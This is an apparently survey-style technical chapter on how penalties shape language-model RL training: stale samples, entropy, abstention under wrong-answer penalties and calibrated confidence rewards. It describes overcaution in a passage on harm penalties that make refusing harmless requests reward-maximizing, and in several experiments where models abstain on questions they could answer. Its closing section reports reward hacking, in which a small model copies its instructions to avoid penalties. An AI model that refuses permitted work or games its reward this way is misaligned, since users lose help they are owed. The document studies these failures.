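Many training systems generate answers on one set of machines and update the model on another, so some answers come from an older version of the model. In Decugis and colleagues' programming experiments, answers could be up to 30 updates old. This delay can make penalties more dangerous, because they may push the model away from mistakes it has already stopped making.

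Suppose an older version of the model gave a wrong answer A 60% of the time, but the current model gives it only 1% of the time. A batch of 100 answers from the older version would contain A about 60 times, while a fresh batch would contain it about once. Without any correction, training on the old batch therefore pushes A down about 60 times as hard as training on the fresh one.

Rewarding an answer has less effect as the answer becomes more likely. If the model already gives the answer 99% of the time, another reward raises its logit by only 0.01 for a step of size 1. With the same step size, penalizing an answer that has a probability of 1% lowers its logit by 0.99, and this effect doesn't weaken as the answer becomes rarer.

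Once a model has almost stopped giving a wrong answer, penalising that answer again barely lowers its probability, but still raises the probability of the likeliest alternative, whether or not that alternative is right. Repeated penalties for an old mistake can therefore make the model more certain of the answer it is already most likely to give.

PPO and GRPO have two safeguards against this. They multiply each update by the ratio of the token's current probability to its old probability, which makes the push on A as weak as it would be with fresh answers. They also stop penalising a token once its probability has fallen a set fraction below its old value, typically 20%.

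However, these safeguards usually work on one token at a time. Suppose the model no longer starts a solution in a certain way, but would still continue it as before if given that beginning. The later tokens are then as likely as they were when the older version of the model wrote them, so they receive the full penalty even though the model no longer starts solutions that way.

The second safeguard also works in only one direction. If a penalised token has become five times as likely since the old version of the model generated it, its penalty is five times as large. The fading penalties in Xu and colleagues' negative-only method protect more directly against penalising answers that the model already rarely produces.

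Decugis and colleagues' theory of Adam assumes that the model trains on answers it has just generated, but their experiments also used older answers. Some of the drift they measured may therefore have come from the delay between generating answers and training on them.

### Do penalties raise or lower entropy?

Decugis, Yu, Zeng and their colleagues all found that entropy rose when penalties had more weight. Luo and colleagues, however, found in the experiments described earlier that entropy fell when they gave more weight to the least likely tokens in wrong answers. Their threshold can explain much of this apparent conflict, because penalties spread out the model's choices when they fall on confident mistakes but narrow them when they fall on unusual attempts.

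The training algorithm also matters, because Adam raises the probabilities of unused tokens when total penalties exceed total rewards, whichever tokens receive them. This may explain why Gu and colleagues measured lower entropy with a group-relative penalty than with a fixed penalty of 1. If two of eight answers are right, the fixed penalties exceed the rewards by 4, but the group-relative penalties exceed them by only 1.5. On easy problems the group-relative penalties are larger than the fixed ones, so this explanation works only if hard problems influenced the result more.

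The effect of penalties on entropy can change during training. In Wu and colleagues' search agents, entropy rose as the text became garbled, then fell as the agents began to repeat the same tokens. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to probability moving from penalised text to a few tokens that were already likely. A researcher who looked only at entropy might have mistaken the fall for a recovery.

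Models with similar entropy can perform differently depending on how training produced that entropy. Yu and colleagues compared their model with small rewards to one trained by ordinary GRPO with an added reward for entropy, which they adjusted until the two models had almost the same entropy (0.74 and 0.76). With 16 attempts per problem, the model with small rewards solved 92.8% of the MATH problems. The other solved 88.4%, fewer than ordinary GRPO without the entropy reward. Much of the extra entropy in the second model came from repetitive, low-quality text.

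## Penalties for wrong answers: when a language model learns not to answer

The language models in the last two sections had to attempt every question, so they could avoid a penalty only by being right. If "I don't know" earns a reward of 0, a model can also avoid penalties by declining to answer, much as the MysteryPath agents did by staying on safe squares. Designers often want this, because a wrong answer, for example about a drug dose, can do more harm than no answer. But it is hard to get a model to decline only the questions it would probably get wrong.

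### How sure a model has to be

Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L).

When the penalty L is 1, the model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure. This threshold rises to 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9. Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to language models and argued that the models learn to guess under ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

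Telling a model about the penalty has little effect. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, warned eleven leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 25, a model that gets 10% wrong averages −1.6 points per question, so it would have done better to decline every question.

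### Training with three scores

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the penalty during training. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. A second version gave −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. The table shows the percentage of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, first when the models could read retrieved web pages and then when they relied on memory alone.

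| Model and reward | Pages: right | Pages: wrong | Pages: abstained | Memory: right | Memory: wrong | Memory: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| Llama, two scores | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama, three scores | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen, untrained | 49.0 | 38.4 | 12.6 | 30.6 | 48.1 | 21.3 |
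| Qwen, two scores | 53.7 | 45.3 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 64.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, three scores | 50.4 | 17.3 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 8.7 | 66.4 |

The models almost stopped abstaining with two scores. With three, they gave far fewer wrong answers but also declined some questions they could have answered. Qwen's right answers from memory fell by almost a fifth, from 30.6% to 24.9%, while its wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%.

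The models learned to abstain selectively. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that was not part of the training, Llama abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before. Wei and colleagues also tried R-Tuning, which uses no rewards or penalties. The model learns to copy the correct answers to most questions, and to write "I don't know" for those it failed in all 256 attempts. That model abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and solved 2.4%, so penalties are not the only cause of excessive abstention.

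An unreliable grader can also make abstaining the best choice. In most of these experiments, another language model judged the answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced that judge with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on 96.4% of questions and got almost none right, probably because the rule rejected right answers in unexpected wording. If a model is right 60% of the time but the grader accepts only half of its right answers, its measured success rate is 30%, below the 50% it needs for answering to be better than abstaining.

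### Changing the score for "I don't know"

A designer can also move the threshold by giving abstentions a score of their own. If "I don't know" earns a, answering pays when

p > (L + a) / (1 + L).

Wei and colleagues tried three values of a with Llama, keeping L at 1.

| Score for abstaining | Calculated threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
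| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the score for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 percentage points, replacing 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones. Wei and colleagues call this excessive abstention, but the model seems to have done roughly what the reward encouraged. A threshold of 75% rewards the model for declining questions it would get right between 50% and 75% of the time, and about 63% of the lost answers were right.

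In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) also varied the score for abstaining, while keeping the penalty for wrong answers at 1. They found that moderate abstention scores could substantially reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. According to Mohamadi and colleagues, the scores ranged from −0.95 to 0.3, which correspond to thresholds of 2.5% and 65%.

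The same calculation shows how penalties for harmful answers can lead a model to refuse harmless requests. Suppose helping with a harmless request earns 1, helping with a harmful one loses 9, and any refusal loses 0.2 for being unhelpful. Helping then has the higher expected reward only if the request is more than 88% likely to be harmless. If the penalty for harm is 99, the threshold is 98.8%, so the model maximises its expected reward by refusing a type of request that is harmless 98 times out of 100. One correction is to penalise only refusals of harmless requests, but more heavily. With a penalty of 9 for harm and 1 for refusing a harmless request, the threshold falls from 88% to 82%. Heavier penalties for needless refusals would lower it further, but the trainer has to know which requests are harmless.

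### What larger penalties do

Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 for wrong answers on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always lie. With no penalty, the model solved about 84% of the puzzles and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5% and got 3% wrong. It abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

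The model could have solved many of the puzzles it declined. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again after each abstention, up to 64 attempts in all, right answers rose to 92.5% and wrong ones to 7%. About four out of five of the answers it had previously withheld were therefore right. Its first decision to abstain may still have been reasonable, because the model works on a puzzle before deciding whether to answer, and its instructions were to abstain if it couldn't reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens. One attempt may go badly and another may go better.

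After about 80 training steps with a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easier puzzles, but by step 300 it declined only 10% of them. It still declined more than 95% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether.

On difficult problems from the MATH dataset, Qwen3.5-4B reacted more gradually:

| Penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 |
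| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 |

A penalty of 1 almost halved the number of wrong answers, with very few right answers lost. With a penalty of 10, the model lost about three right answers for every wrong one it avoided. The loss is still worthwhile at that penalty, because the model averages 0.35 points per problem, while the model trained without a penalty would average −0.25.

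A single model that can adjust to any penalty would be more convenient. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one on randomly chosen penalties and stated the current penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models.

### Giving up before getting better

A penalty can be too large for a model's current ability even if the model could later learn to meet the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. At the start, 70.1% of the model's answers were right, so answering every problem would break even at a penalty of 0.701 / 0.299 = 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps with penalties above and below this value.

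| Penalty | Accuracy needed | Problems answered after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 99% and 97% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 97% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 94% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 1% or less (two runs) |

With a penalty of 2.93, the model wasn't accurate enough at the start to make answering worthwhile, but it kept answering because its accuracy on the training problems passed 75% within 40 steps. With a penalty of 9.38, accuracy rose only to 80% in one run and 77% in the other before the model stopped answering. It then declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

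Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between improving and giving up. While answering loses reward on average, each update makes abstaining more likely. The model can improve only by answering, so it gets less and less practice. Once all eight responses to a problem are "I don't know", the model learns nothing from that problem. In the puzzle experiment, the penalty of 10 may have left the model just enough attempts to recover, while the penalty of 20 did not.

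They used a logic task with a different safe option to test the importance of improvement. The model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. Answering "yes" always earned a reward, even without a proof, while "no" earned one only if the model's supporting work was right. In a control version, a lottery rewarded "no" answers at the model's original success rate, regardless of the work. Both versions initially offered the same average reward, but only in the first could the model earn more by improving.

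Bottman and Oblomkov ran nine matched pairs of runs in which the safe claim earned more on average at the start. In all nine lottery runs, the model almost entirely stopped attempting cases where the conclusion didn't follow. With real checking, it kept attempting them in five of the nine runs, and two more were undecided at the end.

### How hard questions can silence easy ones

The model's abstentions on problems it always solved suggest that it didn't make a separate decision for each problem. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen. Suppose the model answers with probability P. Training changes the logit for answering, on average, in proportion to

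P(1 − P) × [p(1 + L) − L].

The part in square brackets is the average gain from answering. If the model could adjust P separately for each question, it would learn to answer the questions where this gain is positive and decline the others. In practice, the same parameters influence P for many questions. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of success on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half. With a penalty of 3, answering gains 0.8 on an easy question and loses 2.6 on a hard one. If the two kinds have equal influence on a shared tendency to answer, the average gain is −0.9, and the model becomes less likely to answer either kind.

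The change also becomes harder to reverse. The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when P is 0.01, so the model learns more slowly as it stops answering. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model, partly to prevent this kind of collapse. But Che and colleagues show that the penalty's effect on the decision to answer contains the same factor, so it weakens too.

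In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on a mixture of trivia questions on which answering everything lost points, and tested on 500 separate questions that it could answer well. Within ten updates, its median probability of answering the test questions fell from almost 1 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When the reward signal from the hard training questions was removed, the median probability stayed at 1, so those questions caused the drop.

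In a single run, a larger model with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as quickly but started answering again after more than 6,000 updates.

These experiments made a collapse especially likely. The researchers chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and the model had to decide whether to answer with its first token, before any reasoning. Mohamadi and colleagues' models could work on a problem first and use the result to decide. Che and colleagues suggest that Wei and colleagues' models avoided a collapse partly because answering everything may not have lost points on their training questions. This explanation fits Llama with web pages, which initially gave more right answers than wrong ones. It fits Qwen without web pages less well, because that model initially gave many more wrong answers than right ones and still answered a third of the questions after training.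 A negative average score for answering is therefore probably not enough on its own to make a model stop answering.

GRPO can also change the effective penalty without the designer noticing. If seven of eight responses are "I don't know" and the eighth is wrong, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Once answers are rare, the model therefore learns as if the penalty were 1. It may start answering again when it is only 50% sure, even if the designer set the penalty to 9 to require 90%. With Wei and colleagues' penalty of 1, the intended threshold is already 50%.

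### Keeping the model answering while it learns

If a model gives up because it isn't yet good enough, the designer can make the reward strict later in training. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this in their logic task. They first trained some models with a reward only for valid proofs and refutations, then moved them to the stricter scheme, in which the unproved claim also earned a reward. In three runs, these models kept attempting at least 67% of the cases where the conclusion didn't follow, and ended at 78–82%. Models that started with the stricter scheme fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. For abstention, the designer could similarly start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it as accuracy improves, as engineers do with the penalties for walking robots.

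Che and colleagues would instead remove "I don't know" from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. It earns

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is smallest on average when c equals the true probability of being right. Whoever uses the model can then choose a threshold and discard answers with lower confidence.

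The 2Y term, which rewards correct answers, is essential. Without it, a model that is right 30% of the time and accurately reports 30% confidence earns 0.79 on average, less than the 1 earned by a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence. Adding 2Y raises the first model's average to 1.39 and leaves the second's at 1.

With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, but Mohamadi and colleagues tested a similar method in which the model stated its confidence in words. On MATH, this method did worse than their three-score training whenever wrong answers carried a penalty. The value of confidence reports may therefore depend on how well the model can express what it knows.

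### The model that copied its instructions

A model may find a safe response even when its training doesn't provide one. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, to write social media posts about news articles. The reward, typically between 0.1 and 0.8, was higher when a post was more similar to popular earlier ones. After about 100 steps, the model gave nearly the same response every time, consisting of just the article's title and a link.

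Krishnan and Evans used several penalties to discourage such behaviour:

| Penalised behaviour | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Copying the prompt | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Giving similar responses | 0.1 |
| Repeating phrases | 0.15 to 0.2 |
| Repeating other patterns | 0.2 |
| Giving an empty response | 0.2 |

One post could incur several of these penalties at once. The model eventually began to output its own instructions instead of a post. Krishnan and Evans think the penalties had made any original writing too risky, so the model repeated the text it had seen most often. They cut the penalties by 60% to 75% and reworded the instructions.

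Krishnan and Evans report inconsistent totals. The penalties they list add up to between 0.85 and 1.0, but they say a total of "up to" 0.85 caused the problem. They later say they reduced the maximum from 2.8 to 0.85, which makes 0.85 both the harmful total and the corrected one. The list may show the penalties after the reduction, since a cut from 2.8 to 0.85 is 70%.

They also recommend that the combined penalties not exceed half of a typical positive reward. Half of 0.8 is 0.4, so even their corrected maximum of 0.85 breaks this rule. They based the rule on their experience with one small model and did not compare different penalty totals while keeping everything else the same. They also changed the instructions along with the penalties, so it is unclear which change stopped the copying.
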